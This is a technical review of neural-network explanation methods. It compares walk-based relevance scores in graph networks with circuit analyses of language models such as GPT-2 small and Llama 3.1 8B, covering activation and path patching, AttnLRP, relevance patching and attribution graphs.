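An infection chain of up to four steps corresponds to a walk through four layers, where the walk stays at the same node whenever the chain pauses. The test checks whether the recorded chain is among the highest-scoring walks for the network's prediction that a person will be infected. The top five walks from the fast search AMP-ave included the recorded chain in 94.22% of cases, close to the oracle's result. In the paper's illustrated example, only three chains could have infected the person. These were the top three walks, and the actual chain ranked first.

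Choosing methods to compare against was harder, because no other polynomial-time method produces walks. GNNExplainer scores edges, and other methods score nodes or whole subgraphs. GraphMask comes closer because it identifies removable edges separately for each layer, but it doesn't link an edge in one layer to the edge it continues in the layer below. GNN-LRP does score walks, but using it to score every walk isn't feasible on these graphs.

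The paper therefore compares AMP-ave with two baselines built from Edge-IG, which applies integrated gradients to edges. Both baselines take the 25 highest-scoring edges and form every walk that these edges allow. One scores each walk by the sum of its edge scores, and the other by the product. AMP-ave clearly beat both, but they are weak baselines. If the edge scores are positive, the sum favours long walks because they have more edges, and the product favours short ones if the scores are also below 1.

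A list of plausible chains made without using the trained network might be a harder baseline to beat. The graphs have about 3,991 links on average, so each person has about four incoming links. Going back up to four steps gives roughly 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 routes, and 2% of them, or about seven, start at an initial carrier. Infected people probably have more such routes than average, but five guesses should still succeed fairly often, especially if they favour short routes.

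The oracle is such a list. It doesn't use the trained network, yet it sets the upper limit for the test. A high score therefore shows that the walks match how the disease spread, but not necessarily how the network made its prediction.

### Does the network use the planted answer?

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised the general form of this objection in 2021, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong*. A network may reach the right prediction without using the evidence the test's designers had in mind. A faithful explanation would then score badly, and an unfaithful one could score well by pointing to the expected evidence. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* generates its random graphs with Faber and co-authors' code, but assumes that a well-trained network will use the infection chain.

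For the epidemic, this assumption is partly reasonable. Information in a graph network can only move along links, and this network is almost as accurate as possible, so it must be using routes that lead from carriers to the person in question. But its input contains only the starting point and the links, not the random events that followed. If three chains could have infected someone, the input doesn't show which one did. The network may well use all three, and its calculation gives no special status to the recorded chain.

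The objection is more serious for BA-2motif. A house is a ring of five nodes with one extra link, which separates the roof from the walls. A network could tell a house from a plain ring by that link alone, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the link and its surroundings instead of the whole house.

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* counts every edge of the planted shape as correct. It gives each edge the score of the strongest walk that uses it and works down the ranking until it has found all the correct edges. AMP-ave found them all earlier in the ranking than Edge-IG, GNNExplainer, a gradient heatmap and LRP scores for edges in the input layer. The network classified all the test graphs correctly, but it may not have needed every edge of the shape to do so.

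The paper's lists of neuron-level walks suggest that the network may use more than the planted shape. In one graph, the 54 strongest walks stay within nodes 20 to 24, which appear to be the planted five, and score about 0.130. The next 18 use only other nodes and still score about 0.101. In the second graph, the top 12 walks stay within the same five nodes and score −0.063, while the next 18 are elsewhere and score −0.057. Either the network uses parts of the random graph, or these scores are misleading, perhaps because they cancel when summed over neurons. The motif test can't distinguish these possibilities because it counts any relevance outside the shape as an error.

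One could test whether the planted shape is a fair standard for a given network by changing the random part of the graph, leaving the shape alone, and checking that the output stays nearly the same. If the output changes a lot, the standard is wrong.

### Tests in place of a derivation

The deep Taylor argument doesn't prove that the scores are correct, so the case for GNN-LRP with a positive γ depends on these experiments. Defenders can reply to Sixt and Landgraf that a rule doesn't need a derivation if it predicts what the network does, but this is a good reply only for behaviour that someone has tested.

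Sixt and Landgraf also found that, under an extreme LRP rule, the explanation of a wrong answer looked like the explanation of the right one. Node flipping could miss this fault, because if the same few nodes matter for every class, an explanation that always highlights them will do well for any class. A simple check would be to compute a node order for each class and see whether each order works best for its own class.

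Independent tests would also help. Schnake, Montavon, Müller and Nakajima co-wrote all three papers that report these results, so the people who developed GNN-LRP and its faster versions also chose the competing methods and the settings. This is normal for new methods, but it usually makes them look somewhat better than they do when others test them.

### Nodes or routes

Most of these tests check which nodes matter and reveal little about the routes between them. Node flipping uses walk scores only through subgraph totals. In the two-node graph from the earlier examples, six walks visit both A and B, and their scores add up to 7.5. If we gave all 7.5 to the walk ABA and nothing to the other five, every subgraph would keep its score. The node order and the area under the curve would stay the same, although the account of how information moved would be different. With α between 0 and 1, a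 group's score also depends on how many positions of a walk lie outside the group, but still not on the order in which the walk visits its nodes.

The motif test has the same limitation. It reduces the walks to edges and ignores the layer in which a walk uses each edge, so a method could get a perfect score even if it reversed every walk.

Only the infection test depends on the order of the nodes. It is the best evidence that high-scoring walks resemble real routes, but it compares them with the routes the disease took. Testing them against the network's own routes would require blocking a link in a single layer. Node flipping can't do this because it removes a node from every layer at once. Blocking a link in one layer requires access to the inside of the network, as does patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input.

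## What a circuit claims beyond a set of path scores

A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are the network's components, and its edges are the signals between them. Researchers routinely test circuits by changing the signal on one edge and measuring what happens to the output, a kind of test that walk scores still lack. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a full explanation as this subgraph together with a simpler algorithm whose steps match the activations inside it, and path scores cover at most the subgraph.

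### A circuit for indirect objects

The 2019 language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that does this. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name. Across such sentences, the difference averages 3.56, and the correct name scores higher in 99.3% of them.

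The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head moves information between tokens. It compares a query from the receiving token with a key from each earlier token, turns the matches into attention weights, and uses those weights to add up the tokens' values (the content it copies).

Activation patching tests whether a head matters:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
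2. Run it on a second sentence that lacks the relevant information, and store the head's output. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice.
3. Run the original sentence again with the stored output in place of the head's own. Everything above the head recomputes, and the change in the logit difference is the head's effect.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define a component's causal contribution as the average of this change over many pairs of inputs. It is a total effect, because it includes whatever the head does through later heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver:

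1. Run both sentences and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence with the sender's output from the second sentence, while holding every other head at its original output. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded one, and let everything after the receiver recompute.

If the receiver is the output itself, the second step already gives the answer. Wang and colleagues started there and worked backwards:

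| Receiver | Senders | Role |
|---|---|---|
| the output | name movers | copy a name to the output |
| the name movers' queries | S-inhibition heads | turn attention away from the repeated name |
| the S-inhibition heads' values | duplicate-token and induction heads | signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| the induction heads' keys | previous-token heads | pass information about each token to the next one |

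The full circuit has 26 heads. Together they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

Path patching by itself identifies only which heads are important, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out. Wang and colleagues needed other experiments to find the roles in the last column. For example, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

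### Four standards

To run a circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with three names. Write F(C) for the average logit difference of the circuit C, F(M) for that of the whole model, and C∖K for the circuit without a set of components K. They then apply three criteria:

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K of the circuit's components.
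- Minimality: for every component v, there is a set K of other components such that removing v from C∖K changes the result noticeably.

The completeness criterion accounts for redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit consisting of only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because removing its components breaks the circuit while the model still works.

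The 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference. Every head passes the minimality test, though removing some of them changes the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The circuit is weakest on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class of them, affected the circuit and the model similarly, but a worst-case search found sets whose removal made the two differ by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

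The roles assigned to the circuit's components are a fourth thing to test. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, then repeating Mary's name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The circuit therefore led to a correct prediction about new inputs, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without it.

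Conservation is a much weaker requirement than any of these, because it involves no change to the network.

### One input or many

A path score explains one output for one input, whereas a circuit is supposed to work for every sentence of the same type. The difference matters because some components contribute to any output. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) demonstrate this in *Every Component Is a Lookup* with UNPACK, a method that scores paths through a transformer while holding the gates at their actual values.

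They scored paths for 100 sentences like the one about Mary and John, and heads in the first layer ranked high. They then repeated the analysis on matching sentences with three different names, and so no repeated name to discard. In the third to seventh layers, heads that Wang and colleagues had placed in the circuit appeared among the inputs to the next head along 30 to 70 percentage points less often. For other heads, the drop was at most 19 points. The first-layer heads hardly changed, so they probably act like a constant that every prediction depends on.

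The scores for a single sentence can't distinguish such a constant from the mechanism. Averaging over a dataset, as Schnake and colleagues did for words and chemical bonds, doesn't help, because it doesn't remove a constant contribution. Telling the two apart requires comparing the scores with those for inputs on which the behaviour is absent, and for some tasks good comparison inputs are hard to construct.

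### When the attention moves

Holding gates fixed hides how one input lets another's signal through, as the earlier ReLU examples showed. In the indirect-object circuit, it hides the central connection, which runs from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries and changes which tokens the name movers attend to. A propagation rule that treats attention weights as constants passes relevance only through values, so it can follow Mary's name through a name mover to the output but gives no score to the route from an S-inhibition head through a name mover's query. The explanation would show that the model copied "Mary" but not why it didn't copy "John".

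UNPACK deals with this by dividing a head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values and continuing along all three. The results agree well with path patching. S-inhibition heads always appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries, with a median rank of 1. Duplicate-token heads appeared among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values 95% of the time, also with a median rank of 1. This is good evidence that path scores can recover a circuit's connections without any intervention. However, the equal split is a convention, and Chen, Plaat and van Stein state that their scores measure contributions to the computation that took place, which can differ from causal effects.

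Redundancy can make that difference large. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little took over the copying. Going by path scores from the intact model, we would expect a far larger drop, since the name movers contribute most of the support for the correct name. Finding these backup heads required running the model without the name movers.

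### Units and what they compute

The walks of GNN-LRP visit graph nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. An atom means something to a chemist, but it is part of the input rather than the network's mechanism. Neuron-level walks do pass through parts of the mechanism, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons may explain little. Circuit researchers choose their units with this problem in mind. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads, while others prefer features, which are patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning.

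*MINAR* (2026) finds circuits inside a graph network that learned classic graph algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. Each circuit is a set of connections between the network's own units, chosen from 99,712. Because the network uses the same weights at every node, a circuit of 500 connections can apply to any input graph, whereas a walk through nodes A, B and C describes only one graph.

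Even with good units, a score measures how much passed along a route, not what the units computed. An S-inhibition head, for example, might make the name movers avoid the name "John", or avoid the position where "John" first occurred. The path would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, which feed the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with altered position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8%. These earlier heads therefore mainly send a position rather than a name. Discovering this required specially constructed sentences, and could not have been done by dividing the output among paths.

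### Contributions that cancel

Suppose two paths contribute 10 and −9 to an output. Both rank near the top by absolute score. A circuit that leaves out both changes the output by only 1, so it could still be called faithful. A circuit that includes both would also pass the minimality test, because removing either path alone changes the output a lot. The standards for circuits therefore don't determine whether the pair belongs in the explanation. A list of path scores is more informative here because it shows both paths.

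In GPT-2 small, two of the heads that Wang and colleagues found, the negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to, so they make the correct answer less likely. A diagram of the circuit needs plus and minus signs on its edges to show this.

Cancellation also distorts the path scores, as it did for the neuron with contributions of 6 and −5.9. UNPACK limits the distortion by never dividing by less than 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. For that neuron the divisor becomes 9.52 instead of 0.1, so one unit of credit splits into about 0.63 and −0.62, compared with 60 and −59 under LRP-0, but only 1% of the credit is passed on in total.

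A different kind of cancellation can make a circuit look more faithful than it is. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 87% for the indirect-object circuit compares two averages. If the circuit does better than the model on some sentences and worse on others, the errors offset each other. The paper recommends measuring the discrepancy on each input before averaging.

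### What a drawing of edges leaves out

Most methods for finding circuits return a set of edges. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the usual procedure as keeping an edge if intervening on it worsens the model's performance. A set of edges is too coarse to describe some mechanisms.

Suppose components a and b both feed m, and m feeds c and d. Of the four paths, perhaps only a–m–c and b–m–d matter. This can happen if m holds two numbers, one that a writes and c reads, and another that b writes and d reads. These two paths use all four edges, so a circuit drawn as edges has to include them all, and it looks the same as a circuit in which a–m–d and b–m–c also matter. Path scores distinguish the two cases, because a–m–d and b–m–c score zero in the first.

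The ambiguity disappears if m is a single neuron and the scores come from LRP. Each score is then a product with one factor per edge, times the relevance at the top, so

R(a, m, c) · R(b, m, d) = R(a, m, d) · R(b, m, c)

If the two scores on the left aren't zero, those on the right can't be zero either. Drawing m as two separate nodes would therefore solve the problem, but we would need to know how to split it. This is difficult in a transformer because all components read from and write to one shared list of numbers per token, where different signals can overlap.

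Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to test claims about whole paths. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. Replacing only the first x with a different input tests whether f₁ uses what f₀ computed. If the output stays the same, the path through both layers doesn't matter. Together, the three remaining paths use every edge of the network, so no set of edges could express this claim.

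The same device connects patching to walk scores. In the two-node linear graph from earlier, each of the eight walks can have its own copy of its starting value. Setting A's value to zero only for the walk AAB lowers the output from 13.5 to 12.5, a drop of 1, which equals the walk's score. With ReLUs, the change in output can differ from the score, and the patched run measures the actual change.

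Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used whole-path tests to check a standard account of how transformers continue repeated text. If "so bad" occurred earlier and "so" appears again, the model tends to predict "bad". According to the account, a head in an early layer labels each token with the one before it, and an induction head later uses the label to find what followed "so" the first time. They expressed this as a set of important paths through a small two-layer transformer and fed unrelated text to all other paths into the induction heads. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 100% means that the result matches the model on every example and 0% means that the account is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

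They then added paths in stages. Some let the induction heads use several recent tokens instead of one, and others covered a second behavior of one head, repeating words that had already appeared. This raised the score to 73.5%. Running the same test on the walks that GNN-LRP ranks highest would show how much of a prediction they explain when every other walk carries information from a different input.

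Testing every path this way is impossible in a larger model. In one common version of its graph, GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. It has roughly 10¹⁷ paths, even if we ignore token positions and the difference between queries, keys and values. *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore prunes edges first. For each text, it deletes edges as long as the model's top prediction stays the same, and checks which paths remain. It repeats this for a version of the text that doesn't need the skill being studied and for a version with only the last token. It counts a path as part of the skill if the path often survives for the original text but not for the other two.

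Their final test is less convincing because it doesn't link particular paths to particular skills. Removing any one skill's paths from the pruned graphs reduced accuracy to 8% or less on the samples for every skill. The pruning had kept only edges whose deletion changed the prediction, so almost any further removal should reduce accuracy.

### Circuits against their own standards

A defender of path scores can reply that circuits don't meet their own definition either. If researchers claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, a second search should find the same one. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. In one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or, many different circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in several ways.

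Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, extended the objection to GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each chose the correct name every time with everything outside it set to zero.

This overlap is about twice the 46 edges that two random sets of these sizes would share, though Chen, Jin and colleagues call it close to chance. Their larger experiment also gives some evidence for a common core. In 20 runs with the penalty, 11 edges occurred in every circuit, whereas random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20. With only those 11 edges, the model chose the correct name more than 90% of the time.

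They reduced this core further, to a chain of three edges that still achieved 86.7%. The chain runs from the input through the first layer's feed-forward block to the values of one attention head, and from there to the output. That head is one of the negative name movers of Wang and colleagues. With no input to its queries and keys, it probably attends to all words about equally, and so lowers John's score twice and Mary's once, because John's name occurs twice. If so, the three edges get the right answer by counting names, without the S-inhibition heads or anything else in the published account. Checking only which name scores higher can't distinguish this counting from the published mechanism.

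Whether the core is indispensable depends on how broadly one defines the task. When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded its three edges, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but they did find good ones when they treated sentences that mention Mary first separately from those that mention John first.

Circuits also depend on the details of the method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that ACDC, a widely used search that tests edges one at a time, gave different circuits when the arbitrary order in which it visits the heads of a layer was changed. The circuits averaged 353 edges when the search replaced removed signals with ones from another input, and 2,195 when it replaced them with zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the faithfulness of the original indirect-object circuit changes if one removes edges instead of heads, or uses activations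 from other sentences as replacements instead of averages. It argues that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit and a different algorithm if they had used a different procedure.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how misleading one choice of replacement can be. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, so the selected neurons looked like part of a circuit for capitals. But giving them the values they had for questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, and the model depended on that constant signal. UNPACK's first-layer heads may be a similar case, which suggests that interventions and path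 scores can mislead in the same way when they lack a good contrast.

Yavuz also patched groups of 12 neurons in two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. When the patched-in activations came from a question whose answer is Simba, the models usually came to prefer "Simba". Testing all 4,096 subsets of each group showed that in 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. Such exhaustive tests are possible only for very small groups. A 26-head circuit has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them when testing completeness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims at automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which would reduce the reliance on sampling.

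Chen, Jin and colleagues regard each circuit as a real, causally relevant way in which the model can do the task, and object only to calling any one of them the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. This seems reasonable for practical purposes, but it gives up part of the stronger claim that distinguished circuits from path scores.

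Path scores aren't a safer option than circuits, since they change with the user's choice of γ. Wang and colleagues were able to discover that their circuit was incomplete because their definition implied what should happen when they removed parts of it. A list of walk scores can't be tested this way unless someone adds a claim that could prove false, such as that blocking a walk will lower the output by its score.

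## Relevance-based attribution graphs in language models

Since 2025, several research groups have used LRP to look for circuits in language models. Most present the result as an attribution graph for a single input. Its nodes are internal units, and its edge weights measure how much each unit contributes to the next. Multiplying the weights along a chain of edges gives a path score, so these graphs are the closest relevance methods have come to drawing a circuit.

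Transformers are harder for LRP than graph networks. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and both add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each token. A signal can pass through any of these steps or skip it, so each step at least doubles the number of paths. This is why GPT-2 small has the roughly 10¹⁷ paths mentioned earlier.

Attention is the other complication, because a head multiplies each token's values by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 6, the product is 3. Gradient × input assigns 3 to the weight and 3 to the value, so the total is twice the product.

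### A transformer with frozen gates

The simplest remedy is to treat everything that makes the network nonlinear as a constant. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do this with three parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B:

- The attention weights keep the values they had for the input.
- Each normalisation layer keeps dividing by the same number.
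- The activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The gate keeps its value too.

After that, every step multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the stream. For two steps with matrices M₁ and M₂ and a starting value e, the stream ends at

(I + M₂)(I + M₁)e = e + M₁e + M₂e + M₂M₁e

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The four terms are the four paths: one skips both steps, two use a single step and one uses both. Suppose the stream holds a single number, 2, and M₁ = 0.5 and M₂ = 2. The first step adds 1 and the second adds 6, which gives 9. The paths contribute 2, 1, 4 and 2. The matrices contain the frozen values, so they are different for every input.

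Llama's feed-forward blocks also multiply two signals that come from the input. For these products, Arora and colleagues use the half rule, which gives each factor half the credit. For example, in 3 × 2 = 6, each factor gets 3. With this rule, the total relevance of the residual stream equals the output at every layer.

Frozen parts still influence the output, but the explanation no longer shows how. Suppose a simplified normalisation layer divides the pair (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the output is the first number of the result, 0.6. With the divisor frozen, the 3 gets all the credit, even though changing the 4 to zero would reduce the length to 3 and raise the output to 1.

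### Giving the attention weights a share

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not freeze the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns the matches between queries and keys (the attention scores) into positive numbers that sum to 1. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how the relevance of the weights then moves back to the attention scores and from there to the queries and keys. For the softmax itself, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that AttnLRP's rule is gradient × input. Writing xᵢ for the scores and sᵢ for the weights, the rule is

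R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 1.1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The tokens' values are 4 and 0, so the output is 3. If the weights are treated as constants, the first token's value gets all 3 units of relevance. AttnLRP instead gives 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to its weight. Its softmax rule then passes 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) ≈ 0.41 from the weight to the first score and nothing to the second. The total relevance is now 1.91 rather than 3, so the softmax rule doesn't conserve it. The split is also somewhat arbitrary, because adding 1 to both scores would leave the weights unchanged but change the scores' relevances to 0.79 and −0.38.

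Chen, Plaat and van Stein provide some evidence of what freezing loses. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which GPT-2 small has to avoid the repeated name, and measured how much credit the second "John" gets for a prediction of "John". The figures are percentages of all positive credit:

| Method | Name in that position, not repeated | Name in that position, repeated |
|---|---|---|
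| CP-LRP (frozen attention weights) | 73.9 | 26.2 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | 2.1 |

Both methods give the name less credit when it is repeated, but AttnLRP removes almost all of that credit. CP-LRP probably captures part of the suppression because its frozen weights already reflect the model's reduced attention to John, but it can't credit the components that caused the reduction. Chen, Plaat and van Stein point out that nobody knows the correct values, so the table doesn't establish which method is better.

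### Relevance patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If n(x) is a component's activation for the original input and n(x′) its activation for the second input, the estimate is

(n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

where L is the quantity to explain, such as a logit difference, and the gradient comes from the original input. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

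Attribution patching is a first-order estimate, so it fails where gradient × input fails. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that it is unreliable when the gradient is close to zero at the original activation, because the score is then small however much the component matters. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts that errors are largest where the second-order term of the Taylor expansion dominates.

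Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), so it takes the same number of passes. Multiplying a component's activation n(x) by ρ gives the component's relevance, R = n(x) · ρ.

In their experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for the linear layers, so they did not have to choose a γ. On GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differs from attribution patching only in freezing the normalisation factors and the activation gates. On Qwen2 and Gemma2, it also applies the half rule. They did not freeze the attention weights.

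Freezing the divisor helps when a patch changes the direction of the residual stream but not its length. In the normalisation example, if a patch replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0), the length is still 5, and the output rises from 0.6 to 1, a change of 0.4. With the divisor frozen, the estimate is (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4, which is exact. The gradient gives 0.64 because it includes a change in length that does not occur.

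They tested RelP on the indirect-object task with 100 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in each pair swapped the two names. The table gives the correlation between each estimate and the effects that activation patching measured (AtP is attribution patching):

| Model | Feed-forward: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
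| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

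RelP performs better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the gains for feed-forward blocks are very large. This is the best evidence in the literature covered here that LRP scores can predict the effect of an intervention inside a language model.

A few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation, though. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching is badly wrong about the first feed-forward block, so part of the jump from 0.20 to 0.99 may come from that block. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so scores ten times too large could still have a correlation of 1. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62, but we can't tell from one model whether size is the reason.

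Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to choose between verb forms such as "like" and "likes". The circuits' units were features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, ideally ones with a recognisable meaning. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Integrated gradients with ten steps found similarly faithful circuits but took more computation. The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit because early units often respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

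SAE features don't reproduce the activations exactly. The difference goes into an extra unit, the error node, which has no interpretation. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model, so some of its behaviour depends on signals that the features don't describe.

### From scores to a graph

A list of important units is not yet a graph. To get the edges, Arora and colleagues apply the same calculation between pairs of neurons. If aₛ and aₜ are the activations of a source s and a target t, the edge weight is

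E(s→t) = aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

with the derivative taken in the frozen model. This is the part of t's activation that came from s. Dividing it by aₜ gives a fraction, and multiplying that fraction by t's relevance gives the relevance that flows through the edge.

Suppose t has an activation of 4 and a relevance of 8, and 3 of the 4 came from s. The edge from s to t then carries ¾ × 8 = 6. If half of the activation of s came from an earlier neuron q, the path q–s–t has a score of ½ × ¾ × 8 = 3. GNN-LRP uses the same product to score a neuron-level walk.

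The multiplication works only if each edge measures a direct effect. A derivative from s to t normally includes every route through intermediate neurons, and those routes would be counted again as separate paths. Arora and colleagues therefore stop the gradient at all intermediate feed-forward blocks.

Relevance-based attribution graphs don't block the signal at attention steps, so each edge still combines many routes. Between a neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 20, a signal can pass through or skip each of 15 attention steps, which gives 32,768 combinations, not counting the different heads and tokens. Positive and negative contributions from these routes can cancel within the edge. A path in this kind of graph therefore combines many paths through the model, as a node-level walk does in a graph neural network.

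Pruning keeps the graph readable. In their case studies, Arora and colleagues explain the sum of the five highest logits and keep a neuron only if its relevance is at least 0.5% of that sum. This can remove a mechanism spread across many neurons that each have low relevance. We also can't add up the remaining neurons' scores to measure how much of the output the graph covers, because the scores overlap. If the whole output passes through one neuron and then another, both get full credit, and their scores add up to twice the output.

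*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs from learned features instead of neurons. It replaces the feed-forward blocks with cross-layer transcoders, networks that learn to approximate the blocks using features that may be easier to interpret. The graph therefore describes a partly different model from the original. Using neurons avoids this approximation and requires no extra training.

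### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers have mostly avoided using neurons as units because single neurons are hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons measured the wrong values, because they treated what a feed-forward block writes to the residual stream as its neurons. They instead use the activations inside the block, just after the nonlinear function, and get circuits about 100 times smaller. This may explain why the Pythia study needed so many neurons.

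They tested this on four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find a circuit and 40 to evaluate it. They measured faithfulness by replacing every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation, and completeness by replacing the circuit's own neurons instead, which should make the behaviour disappear. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both measures, similar to the result for SAE features.

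The 200 neurons don't do the task alone. Only feed-forward neurons count as nodes, so all the attention heads keep running. A score of zero corresponds to the model with every feed-forward neuron set to its average. A perfect score therefore means that the circuit restores what the neurons add to the rest of the model, and the attention heads may perform much of the task without appearing in the circuit.

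A second experiment evaluated the edges. Starting with 1,000 neurons and up to 500,000 edges, Arora and colleagues kept the strongest edges and dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing ones. Keeping about 100,000 edges gave a faithfulness above 80%. However, they tested the circuit by setting the dropped neurons to their average values, and did not cut the dropped edges between neurons that stayed. The result therefore shows that edge scores help to choose neurons, but not that the remaining edges are the right ones.

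For a case study, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From the 257 neurons in the graph, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

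By changing a single neuron, Arora and colleagues could also make the model answer most of 50 such questions with the state instead of its capital. These are good tests of what the groups do. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because those neurons made sense, and the other 234 may contain parts of the mechanism that make less sense.

### ADAG

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this hand-sorting with an automatic procedure. It takes RelP graphs of neurons for a whole dataset and describes each neuron with two lists, one of each input token's contribution to the neuron and one of the neuron's contribution to each of the top output logits. It then groups neurons for which both lists are similar, though people still choose the number of groups. A language model writes descriptions of each group, and another scores each description by using it to predict the lists.

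The language model's descriptions matched the data about as well as a human expert's for the inputs (correlations of 0.774 and 0.779) and better for the outputs (0.812 and 0.648). However, the comparison favours the language model, because the procedure kept the highest-scoring of its 20 attempts.

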